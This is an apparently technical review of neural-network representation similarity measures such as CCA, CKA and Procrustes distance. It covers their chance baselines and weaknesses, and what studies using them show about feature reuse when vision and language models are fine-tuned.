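Let X be the table of activations in one layer, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron. Let Y be the table for the other layer, with the same inputs in the same order. The investigator first subtracts each column's mean from the values in that column. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, so XᵀY has one entry for each pairing of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y. To get that entry, the investigator multiplies the two neurons' mean-subtracted activations for each input and adds up the products.

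**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted combination of the neurons in X and a weighted combination of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The i-th canonical correlation is

ρ_i = max corr(X a_i, Y b_i)

where a_i and b_i are the weights for the two layers. The usual score is the mean of these correlations over the m neurons of the smaller layer:

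mean CCA = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_m) / m

Mean CCA counts a combination that barely varies as much as one that dominates the layer, and two variants try to correct this. SVCCA first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions along which its activations vary most. It usually keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. PWCCA keeps all the correlations but takes a weighted average:

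PWCCA = Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i, where α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|

Here h_i = X a_i contains the values of the i-th combination, x_j contains the activations of neuron j, and ⟨h_i, x_j⟩ is the sum of their products. The weight α_i is large when the combination accounts for much of the original neurons' activations. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the two layers can change the score.

**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, compares relationships between inputs. For each layer, the investigator calculates how similar every two inputs are by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. This gives two tables with n rows and n columns, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The score is high if inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other:

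linear CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Other versions of CKA use a different formula for the similarity of two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of formula made little difference, and most later studies use the linear version.

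**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one layer onto the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use its squared form:

d = min ‖XR − Y‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

R is any rotation or reflection. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure how strongly the table stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing X and Y by their Frobenius norms first removes differences in overall scale and keeps the distance between 0 (a perfect match) and 2.

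**Mutual nearest neighbours** ignores distances except to find which inputs are closest to each other. For each input i, the investigator finds its k nearest neighbours in each layer, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many appear in both sets:

neighbour overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that an average input keeps three of its ten nearest neighbours.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores all invertible linear transformations |
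|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | No, because rotation changes the weights | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes, normalised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |

### A layer with two neurons

A small example shows how much a high score can miss. Suppose a layer, X, has two uncorrelated neurons, whose squared activations over all inputs add up to 9 for the first and 1 for the second. We then delete the second neuron and compare X with the remaining layer, Y.

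XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √(81 + 1) = √82. YᵀY is the single number 9, and ‖XᵀY‖_F² is 81. Therefore

linear CKA = 81 / (9√82) = 9 / √82 ≈ 0.994

The CKA score would still be almost perfect if the first neuron encoded the brightness of a retinal photograph and only the second, deleted neuron encoded whether the eye was diseased. The deletion would then have removed everything the network needed for its task.

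The normalised Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 × 3/√10, or about 0.10. That is 5% of the distance's range, whereas CKA is only 0.6% of its range below a perfect score. They differ because CKA squares the variances, so it weights the two neurons 81 to 1. Mean CCA is 1 if the average covers only the smaller layer's one neuron, as in the formula above, and 0.5 if it covers both original neurons.

### Testing the measures against function

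Ding and colleagues proposed judging measures as doctors judge diagnostic tests, by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough not to respond to changes that don't.

A test of specificity compared pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. One would expect layer 7 of one model to resemble layer 7 of the other more than it resembles distant layers of its own model. By PWCCA, however, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance fell between these two measures, separating layers once they were four or five apart.

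To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on the rest to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted the deletion as detectable once the similarity score showed a larger difference than changing the random seed would.

| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
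|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. By the time the deletions noticeably changed the CKA score, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is the two-neuron problem in a real network, since the small components that barely affect CKA carried information about the reviews.

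These tests assume that a change of seed is unimportant, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that measures function directly. They collected sets of representations, took the most accurate one in each set as a reference, and calculated how far the others were from it, both in accuracy and by each measure. A useful measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

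| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, sentence pairs that defeat simple word matching | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
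| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, image networks | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | Not computable |

CKA did best when the layers differed in depth and worst of the three when they differed in their small components. Procrustes was always close to the best on the first three tasks, so it is the safest choice when an investigator does not know what kind of difference to expect. PWCCA could not be computed for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than inputs.

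The third row is the most relevant to fine-tuning because it compares 100 models fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT. Their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures picked up part of this variation, even though the researchers calculated the scores on ordinary sentences rather than the HANS sentences that exposed it.

Every measure failed in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little in these tests, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to measure. All of these scores can miss differences in representation that affect a network's behaviour on unusual inputs.

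### Changing the score without changing the function

CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one group of inputs moves away from the rest in a layer's activations and everything else stays the same. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

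(r / (1 − r)) × (‖mean of the group‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where r is the group's share of the inputs, x is the activation vector of a single input in the original layer, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. If the group is one typical input among 10,000 and D is 100, the limit is about 0.001. A single outlier can therefore make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated, although it has to move very far to do so.

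Moving the representations of a whole class of images lowers CKA over a shorter distance, and it need not affect classification. Davari and colleagues moved the representations of some images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and moved representations quickly fell to 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning a classifier may well push classes apart in a similar way, so a low CKA between a source model and a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model has lost distinctions the source model made.

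The researchers then trained a network to keep its outputs while moving its CKA scores towards values they chose. They could make its first and last layers look highly similar, or all its layers look dissimilar, and in both cases accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the chart of its layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree, with accuracy at 85.5%. To reach high scores between layers, the training had moved the representations of some images of one class far away from the others, the kind of shift their formula describes. Nobody fine-tunes a network with this aim, and Davari and colleagues say some of these changes may be rare in practice. They recommend using several measures together, especially when a network's training history is unknown.

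A more basic reason scores and function can disagree is that many different representations can support the same behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Some of their solutions to a task determine how similar the representations of any two inputs must be, while others allow that similarity to change without affecting the output. Representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA, reflected function reliably only for the first kind of solution.

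*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found the same asymmetry in experiments. When its measure of representational similarity was close to 1, two representations almost always supported nearly equal accuracy, but nearly equal accuracy was also common at low similarity. CKA is a different measure, and the two-neuron example shows that it can be close to 1 when accuracy has collapsed, so a high CKA is not reliable evidence of similar accuracy.

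### A wider benchmark

Ding and colleagues tested only a few measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers connected by citations). Of its six tests, two check whether the scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained on different labels, with different misleading clues, or on images or text altered to different degrees. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network receive lower similarity scores.

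No measure did well on every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure, ranked first for images. It is a form of neighbour overlap that divides the number of neighbours two layers share by the total number found in either layer. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half. *From Layers to Networks*, a 2026 paper that proposes new measures, still uses the benchmark and also describes performance as very dependent on the task.

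The test with misleading clues is particularly relevant to feature reuse because it checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different features. The researchers added an artificial marker to the training data that indicated the correct label, and varied how often the marker was right. Only networks trained with a reliable marker could learn to use it. On one set of photographs, CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00. On fine-tuned BERT models that classified film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, Procrustes scored 0.43, and the best of the 24 measures scored only 0.64. A similarity score may therefore fail to show that two fine-tuned language models use different features.

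Small decisions about preparing the data also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. For one network that classified items in a graph, the correlation between the score and differences in output was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. Apart from the test of layer order, the benchmark covers only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for the early layers, where we would expect a fine-tuned network to keep the most from its source.

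### Comparing representations by what they can predict

Feng and colleagues took a different approach. They argued that people value a representation for the tasks it supports, so a comparison should start from those tasks. To calculate their transferred discrepancy, an investigator freezes both networks, trains a new head on each for the same task, and measures how much the predictions differ:

TD = (1/n) Σ d(f(x_i), g(x_i))

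Here f(x_i) and g(x_i) are the two heads' predictions for input i, and d measures their disagreement, such as by the squared difference. The discrepancy for a set of tasks is the largest value for any task in the set.

In the two-neuron example, the discrepancy depends on the task, as it should. If the label follows the remaining neuron, both heads predict it equally well and the discrepancy is 0. If the label follows the deleted neuron and has a variance of 1, the head on the full layer predicts it exactly while the head on the reduced layer can only predict the average, so the discrepancy is 1.

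For linear heads, Feng and colleagues proved that the largest discrepancy over a broad set of tasks depends on the canonical correlations between the two layers, which links their method to CCA. Their method also has a weakness similar to CCA's. When each layer has more neurons than there are inputs, a linear head on either layer can usually fit any labels, so both heads match the training labels and the discrepancy on the training inputs is 0. The investigator then has to compare predictions on new inputs.

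The method suits questions about retention because the investigator can choose the source model's original task. A small discrepancy would mean that the heads can still produce much the same answers from both networks. But the result applies only to the chosen tasks, and Ding and colleagues warn that a handful of probes may miss other differences.

### The score that chance produces

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated representations would score. This null baseline is often well above zero. Suppose that two layers have d neurons each, that all their activations are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, and that the layers have nothing to do with each other. In the formula for linear CKA, the products K_ij L_ij for two different inputs are as often negative as positive, so they cancel out on average. The products for an input paired with itself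 do not cancel, because the similarity of an input to itself is always positive and averages d in each layer. The n inputs together contribute about nd² to the numerator. In the denominator, the squared entries of each table add up to about nd² + n²d. Dividing gives

expected linear CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

Two unrelated layers with 768 neurons each, a common width for transformers, score about 0.79 on 200 inputs, about 0.43 on 1,000 and about 0.07 on 10,000. A small medical test set might have only 200 inputs. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions than there are neurons, so the baseline score for unrelated layers is usually lower than this formula gives, but it still depends on the network and the number of inputs.

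The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images. Another remedy is a debiased version of CKA, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends when inputs are scarce. This version leaves out the pairing of each input with itself and makes some smaller adjustments, so that unrelated layers score about 0 on average.

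Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any measure. The investigator shuffles the rows of Y, so that the activations for one image now stand beside those for another. This keeps everything about the two layers except the correspondence between inputs. Repeating the shuffle K times gives K scores that could have arisen by chance, and the p-value is

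p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. To express how far a score exceeds chance, the researchers put the real score and the shuffled ones in order and take as a threshold, τ, the value that about 95% of them do not exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (s_max − τ))

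where s is the raw score and s_max is the highest the measure allows, usually 1. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.44 becomes 0.29. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect match remains 1.

Neighbour overlap needs much less correction. Two unrelated layers are expected to share a fraction k/(n − 1) of an input's k nearest neighbours, where n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01, however many neurons the layers have.

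The number of layers also inflates the reported score. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is likely to be higher than a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately does not correct for this, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one network, recalculate all the scores, and record the highest. Repeating this shows how high the best match would be by chance.

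The corrections can change a conclusion. Several studies had reported that image and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models did tend to share more close neighbours with the image models, but the apparent similarity in overall geometry came largely from the models' width and depth.

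The shuffle used for calibration assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false if, for example, a test set contains several x-rays from each patient. The investigator then has to restrict the shuffling to preserve the groups. Calibration also does not correct scores that are too low. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026), each scene had one caption that described only part of it, which lowered the measured CKA between image and language models. Correcting for this changed which language models scored higher.

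### Why chance is too low a bar for fine-tuning

Shuffling tests whether two representations have any relationship. A fine-tuned model and its source would almost certainly pass, but so would many pairs of networks with no common origin. Photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in any network, especially in the early layers, so even unrelated networks tend to represent the same pairs of photographs as similar. Shuffling removes this shared pattern from the baseline, along with everything else the networks have in common, so a p-value of 0.005 is not evidence that the fine-tuned model kept anything from pretraining.

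Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels for the same images and with an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was relatively high, but their filters looked drastically different, and probes confirmed that their features were not equally useful. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets also have similar early layers. We should therefore expect high similarity in the early layers even without inheritance.

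A model trained from scratch shows how much similarity to the source model arises without inherited weights. Suppose the calibrated CKA with the source model is 0.70 for the fine-tuned model and 0.65 for the scratch-trained one. Both scores are far above chance, but the pretrained start accounts for a difference of only 0.05. If the scratch-trained model scored 0.20, the 0.70 would be much stronger evidence of retention, though it still would not mean that 70% of the source model's representations survived. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the results of stitching, which tests whether one network's later layers can work with another's early ones.

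A single scratch-trained model is not enough, because its score also depends on its random start. With 19 of them, an investigator can rank the fine-tuned model's score among the controls' scores, as Gröger and colleagues rank a real score among shuffled ones. If the fine-tuned model is closer to the source than all 19, the p-value is 1/20. Unlike in the shuffling test, a low p-value here is evidence that the pretrained weights had an effect. All the comparisons should use the same inputs and the same pairs of layers, chosen in advance. Calibrating each score is still worthwhile, because networks of equal width can use different numbers of effective dimensions and so have different chance baselines.

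The investigator should also compare the lowest layers of each model trained from scratch with the same layers before training, because in a large network these layers hardly change even when they start from random weights.

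## How much layer representations change during fine-tuning

The most direct measurement compares a layer's representation before and after training. Raghu and colleagues did this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for networks that learned to grade retinal photographs, some starting from ImageNet weights and some from random ones. In every network design, the lowest layers stayed closest to their starting point. The first layer of ResNet-50 stayed especially close, even when it started from random weights.

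The random starts therefore serve as the control. ResNet-50 has a first layer followed by four stages of several layers each. In the first layer and first stage, representations stayed clearly closer to their starting point when training began from pretrained weights than when it began from random ones. In the later stages, training changed pretrained and random layers by similar amounts, so the comparison gives no sign of reuse there.

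Raghu and colleagues also paired ResNet-50s with different starting weights and measured how similar their first layers were before and after training. Pairs that started out more alike ended up more alike. Initial similarity accounted for about 75% of the variation in final similarity when a pretrained network was paired with a randomly initialized one, and 84% when both were randomly initialized. They found no such relationship in the higher layers or in a much smaller network.

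Pretraining affected what the upper layers learned, even though these layers did not stay unusually close to the source model. In the top two stages, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 was less similar to a scratch-trained one than two scratch-trained ones were to each other, so the difference was larger than a change of random start would produce.

### Sibling models can agree without retaining much

Two siblings start from the same weights, so one might take their similarity as a measure of what both kept. Raghu and colleagues compared siblings with pairs of scratch-trained networks, again using CCA:

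| ResNet-50 on retinal photographs | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings | 0.865 | 0.559 | 0.421 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
| Two scratch-trained models | 0.647 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.276 |
| Difference | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.037 |

Most of the similarity between siblings also arises between networks that don't share starting weights. The similarity that does depend on shared starting weights shrinks with depth and almost disappears in the last stage.

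Neyshabur and colleagues added the comparison with the source model. They trained ResNet-50s on 50,000 chest x-rays and measured CKA:

| ResNet-50 on chest x-rays | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and source | 0.6225 | 0.4592 | 0.2896 | 0.1877 | 0.0453 |
| Two siblings | 0.6710 | 0.8230 | 0.6052 | 0.4089 | 0.1628 |
| Fine-tuned and scratch-trained | 0.0036 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 0.0808 |
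| Two scratch-trained models | 0.0016 | 0.0088 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0424 |

In stage 1, two models fine-tuned from the same source have a similarity score of 0.82 with each other, but a fine-tuned model scores only 0.46 with the source. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the two fine-tuned models reuse the same features, but the models could also be similar because fine-tuning changed both in the same way.

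CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' tables of input similarities, so we can roughly estimate how much of the agreement could come from such shared changes. If each sibling had a CKA of 0.46 with the source and the two had otherwise changed in unrelated ways, their CKA with each other would be about 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21. The measured value is 0.82, so most of the agreement in this stage probably comes from changes that both siblings made. Sibling similarity would therefore greatly overestimate retention.

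Sibling similarity can also understate similarity to the source, so it can't replace a direct comparison. When Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the measurements on clip art, the siblings scored 0.19 with each other in stage 1 and 0.12 in stage 4, while a fine-tuned model scored 0.25 and 0.50 with the source. In stage 4, the siblings had each kept some resemblance to the source but had changed in different directions.

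The chest x-ray table does not compare the scratch-trained model with itself before training, so some of the 0.62 in the first layer may reflect that low layers generally change little during training. It also does not compare the scratch-trained model with the source.

### Why the scratch-trained pairs score near zero

The score of 0.0004 in the bottom row of that table is about what one would expect from unrelated layers, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Kornblith and colleagues found that even networks trained on different datasets have similar early layers by CKA. In the retinal study, two ResNet-50s trained from scratch scored 0.647 in the first layer, though this was measured with CCA rather than CKA.

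Such a low score is especially odd in the first layer, where each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels. Neighbouring pixels in an x-ray usually have almost the same brightness, so even random filters respond largely to the brightness of the patch. The first layers of two networks should therefore produce somewhat similar outputs before any training.

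Overfitting could explain this, because the scratch-trained networks went through the x-rays 400 times, enough to overfit. But two scratch-trained models also scored below 0.01 in every part of the network on clip art, where the researchers saw no severe overfitting.

Both experiments used a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalization, which keeps each channel's activations at a standard scale. Without it, a few images might produce extremely large activations. Davari and colleagues showed that a small group of outliers can pull CKA close to zero even when two layers are otherwise identical. Scratch-trained networks could each have their own outliers, while siblings might inherit the same ones, which would also make the siblings look more alike. Recalculating the scores without the images that produce the largest activations would test this.

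The same pattern would appear if the calculation had depended on the order of the neurons, which siblings share and scratch-trained networks do not. CKA as defined ignores that order, so the calculation would have to have departed from the formula, and nothing in the paper indicates that it did. Until the cause is known, the near-zero scores are poor evidence that scratch-trained networks have no features in common.

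### A transformer and a convolutional network

Matsoukas and colleagues also measured CKA on chest x-rays and their four other medical datasets, and found no such gap. They compared ResNet-50s that started from full pretrained weights with ones that started from only the statistics of those weights. After training, the two groups had similar features in all but the final layers. They suggest that a convolutional network's built-in assumptions lead it to these features from either starting point. They calculated CKA in batches of 128 images, with a published correction for small batches, and averaged the scores over five runs.

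Matsoukas and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its source, and took high similarity between a layer and its source as evidence that the fine-tuned model reuses that layer's features. The vision transformer DeiT-S stayed most similar to its source in the early and middle layers and diverged in the later ones. ResNet-50 stayed similar until the final layers. With more target data, both models began to diverge at earlier layers.

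Their control supports this reading better for DeiT-S than for ResNet-50. When DeiT-S started from weight statistics alone, training changed its representations throughout the network, so the stability of its early layers after full pretraining probably depends on the pretrained features. When ResNet-50 started from weight statistics, training changed mainly its middle and upper layers. Its lower layers stayed similar to their starting point with or without pretrained features, as in the retinal study.

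In DeiT-S, the first few layers of the network initialized from weight statistics resembled layers throughout the first half of the pretrained network after fine-tuning. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that a network without pretrained features quickly learns what features it can in a few layers, because it has too little data to do better. The resemblance came mainly from the activations for individual image patches. The features of the separate class token, which gathers information for the final answer, depended on how the network was initialized.

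### When deeper layers stay closer to the source

The finding that only the lowest layers exceed the random-start control does not hold for every kind of transfer. Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour (2020), in *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline an organ in a three-dimensional scan. An encoder extracts features from the scan, and a decoder uses them to label each point. For each layer, they used a weighted form of CCA to measure how similar the representations were before and after training, then subtracted the average similarity for ten scratch-trained networks from the average for ten fine-tuned ones.

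| Source task and target task | Early encoder | Late encoder | Early decoder | Late decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver in MRI, then liver in CT | 0.123 | 0.339 | 0.690 | 0.530 |
| Pancreas and spleen in CT, then liver in CT | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| Cortical plate in newborns, then in younger fetuses | 0.164 | 0.394 | 0.392 | 0.611 |
| Hippocampus, then cortical plate in younger fetuses | 0.120 | 0.305 | 0.239 | 0.224 |

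The cortical plate is the layer of the developing brain that becomes the cortex. In all four cases, the late encoder exceeded the control by more than the early encoder did. The decoder exceeded the control most when the source and target involved the same organ. A network that has learned the shape of a liver from MRI can use much of what it learned on CT, but the upper layers of a network that classifies photographs contain little that would help it grade a retina.

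A training experiment supports this interpretation. Karimi and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of the liver MRI model and reached an overlap of more than 0.95 with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. Training the full network gave about 0.97. They obtained equally accurate models by freezing the pretrained decoder and training only the encoder, so the decoder worked on CT scans without changing.

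The study also reports that fine-tuned networks differed from one another as much as scratch-trained ones did. Each fine-tuned network came from a different pretrained model, so they were not siblings and this finding does not contradict the sibling results. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned and scratch-trained networks form separate clusters, but its published similarity scores are higher between the two groups than within them. The conclusion would make sense if the scores were distances.

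In *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding*, Thomas, Lindenberger and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell from a brain scan what a person was doing or looking at. The fine-tuned models were generally very similar to their source, as measured by CKA, and less similar to models trained from scratch. The researchers attributed the benefit of pretraining to feature reuse, but they did not compare the randomly initialized networks before and after training. Some of the similarity may therefore arise because low layers ordinarily change little during training.

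In the same study, representations that CKA rates as very similar supported quite different levels of performance, although the last layers changed more than the others. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new output layer, their two designs reached 54.7% and 64.5% accuracy on a four-category task. When they trained all the weights, accuracy rose to 82.1% and 83.5%.

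### Altered labels as a yardstick

Since a raw similarity score has no natural meaning, an investigator needs similar cases to compare it with. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, created such cases by altering the labels of the target data. For a dataset with D classes, numbered from 0 to D − 1, they replaced each label y with

y_d = (y + Y) mod D

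where Y is a random whole number from 0 to d and "mod D" means that the count returns to 0 after the last class. With ten classes and d = 3, an image from class 0 receives the label 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Setting d to 0 leaves the labels unchanged, and setting it to 9 makes them completely random. The researchers also shifted every label by the same amount, which preserves the classes and changes only their names.

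The experiments used a small convolutional network with four blocks, and each was repeated with five random seeds. When the network started from random weights, the more random the labels were, the less its representations changed, especially in the early layers. With only a few images, it could memorise random labels almost entirely in its last layer. When the network was instead pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on 5,000 further images, the more random the labels were, the more its representations changed. With the original labels, the early layers hardly changed.

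After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the network's representations were more similar to those of the untrained network than to those of the source model. Goerttler and Obermayer say that the network had "unlearned" structure it could not use. Shifting the labels or switching to photographs of house numbers changed the early layers more than the original labels did, but much less than random labels did. In both cases, the final representations were closer to those of the source model than to those of the untrained network, which is good evidence that the pretrained structure still influenced the result.

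Random labels are an imperfect reference point because they are harder to fit, so they may change a network more just because training has more errors to correct. A real task could then cause less change because it is easier, even if the network reused little. The direction of the change, back towards the untrained representation, is more informative than its size, because greater difficulty does not obviously explain why the representation would move that way.

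Goerttler and Obermayer (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations*, argue against interpreting similarity scores directly or comparing layers by how similar they remain to their starting points. Early layers change less than later ones even in ordinary training from random weights. One reason, according to Karimi and colleagues, is that each layer receives its input from the layers below, so its representation reflects their changes as well as its own. A late layer can therefore get a low similarity score even if fine-tuning left its weights unchanged.

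For this reason, the fall in similarity to the source from 0.62 in Neyshabur and colleagues' first layer to 0.05 in their last does not show that the first layer retained fourteen times as much. A valid comparison looks at the same layer under different conditions, as the retinal study did. In the 2024 work, smaller networks tended to unlearn their pretraining when the data had no meaningful structure, while larger ones still used what they had learned. Large networks also change less when trained from random starts, so their stability alone would not show that they were using their pretraining.

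### Language models

Recent studies of language models have mostly found little change until late in the network. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the CKA similarity between OLMo2-32B and a version fine-tuned to reproduce example answers stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64. The researchers repeated the analysis with different random seeds to guard against an accident of one training run, but this doesn't show how similar the representations would be if the fine-tuned model had retained nothing. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of four smaller models. They used each model's output head to read an answer from every layer and found that fine-tuning had improved the answers mostly in the later layers.

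Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, which can still change the representations. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applied LoRA to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which answers people prefer. The representations changed most in the middle and final layers, as measured by both CKA and CCA. A training penalty that kept the model closer to its source reduced the change. A weak penalty that still allowed moderate change gave the best results, while one 100 times stronger could restrict learning too much.

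These studies do not show whether full or low-rank fine-tuning preserves more, because their models, tasks and training data differ. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a more controlled comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with each method, using the same prompts for each task, and compared representations of Wikipedia text using CKNNA, a version of CKA based only on close neighbours. Similarity to the source model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

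The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning seems to depend more on the training answers than on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already had some chance of producing, so the result tends to stay close to the original model. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, it preserved earlier skills about as well as reinforcement learning itself. They measured performance on earlier tasks, which does not establish that the representations were equally well preserved.

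*PRISM* (2026) followed three language models through mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data, and then through reinforcement learning. CKA between the mid-trained and final models stayed above 0.998 at every layer. However, the study used only 200 prompts for each type of text, and by the chance formula for linear CKA, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 on 200 inputs, though real activations usually have a lower baseline. The comparison with mid-training is therefore more informative than the high score itself. Mid-training lowered CKA on the same prompts, in different layers for different models, so the measure could detect change.

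Sibling models that control robots also resemble one another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared OpenVLA, which outputs movements as a series of discrete symbols, with versions fine-tuned to output continuous values. Fine-tuning mainly changed the final third of the layers. Four versions fine-tuned on different sets of tasks were much more similar to one another (0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer) than to the original. These figures are cosine similarities between average activations, which can hide changes in the activations for individual images. Since the four versions had different training tasks but the same new output format, the format probably explains much of what they share in the late layers.

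Which layers fine-tuning changes most may depend partly on the source model as well as on the new task. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to find layers in the original model where the representation changes abruptly from one layer to the next. Supervised fine-tuning altered these same layers most.

None of these studies compares the change with that in a model trained from scratch. That comparison would be of limited use for a large language model, which learns little from a small fine-tuning dataset alone. Goerttler and Obermayer's method would be more practical. An investigator could fine-tune the same source model on the same prompts with the answers shuffled, then compare each layer with its counterpart after ordinary fine-tuning.

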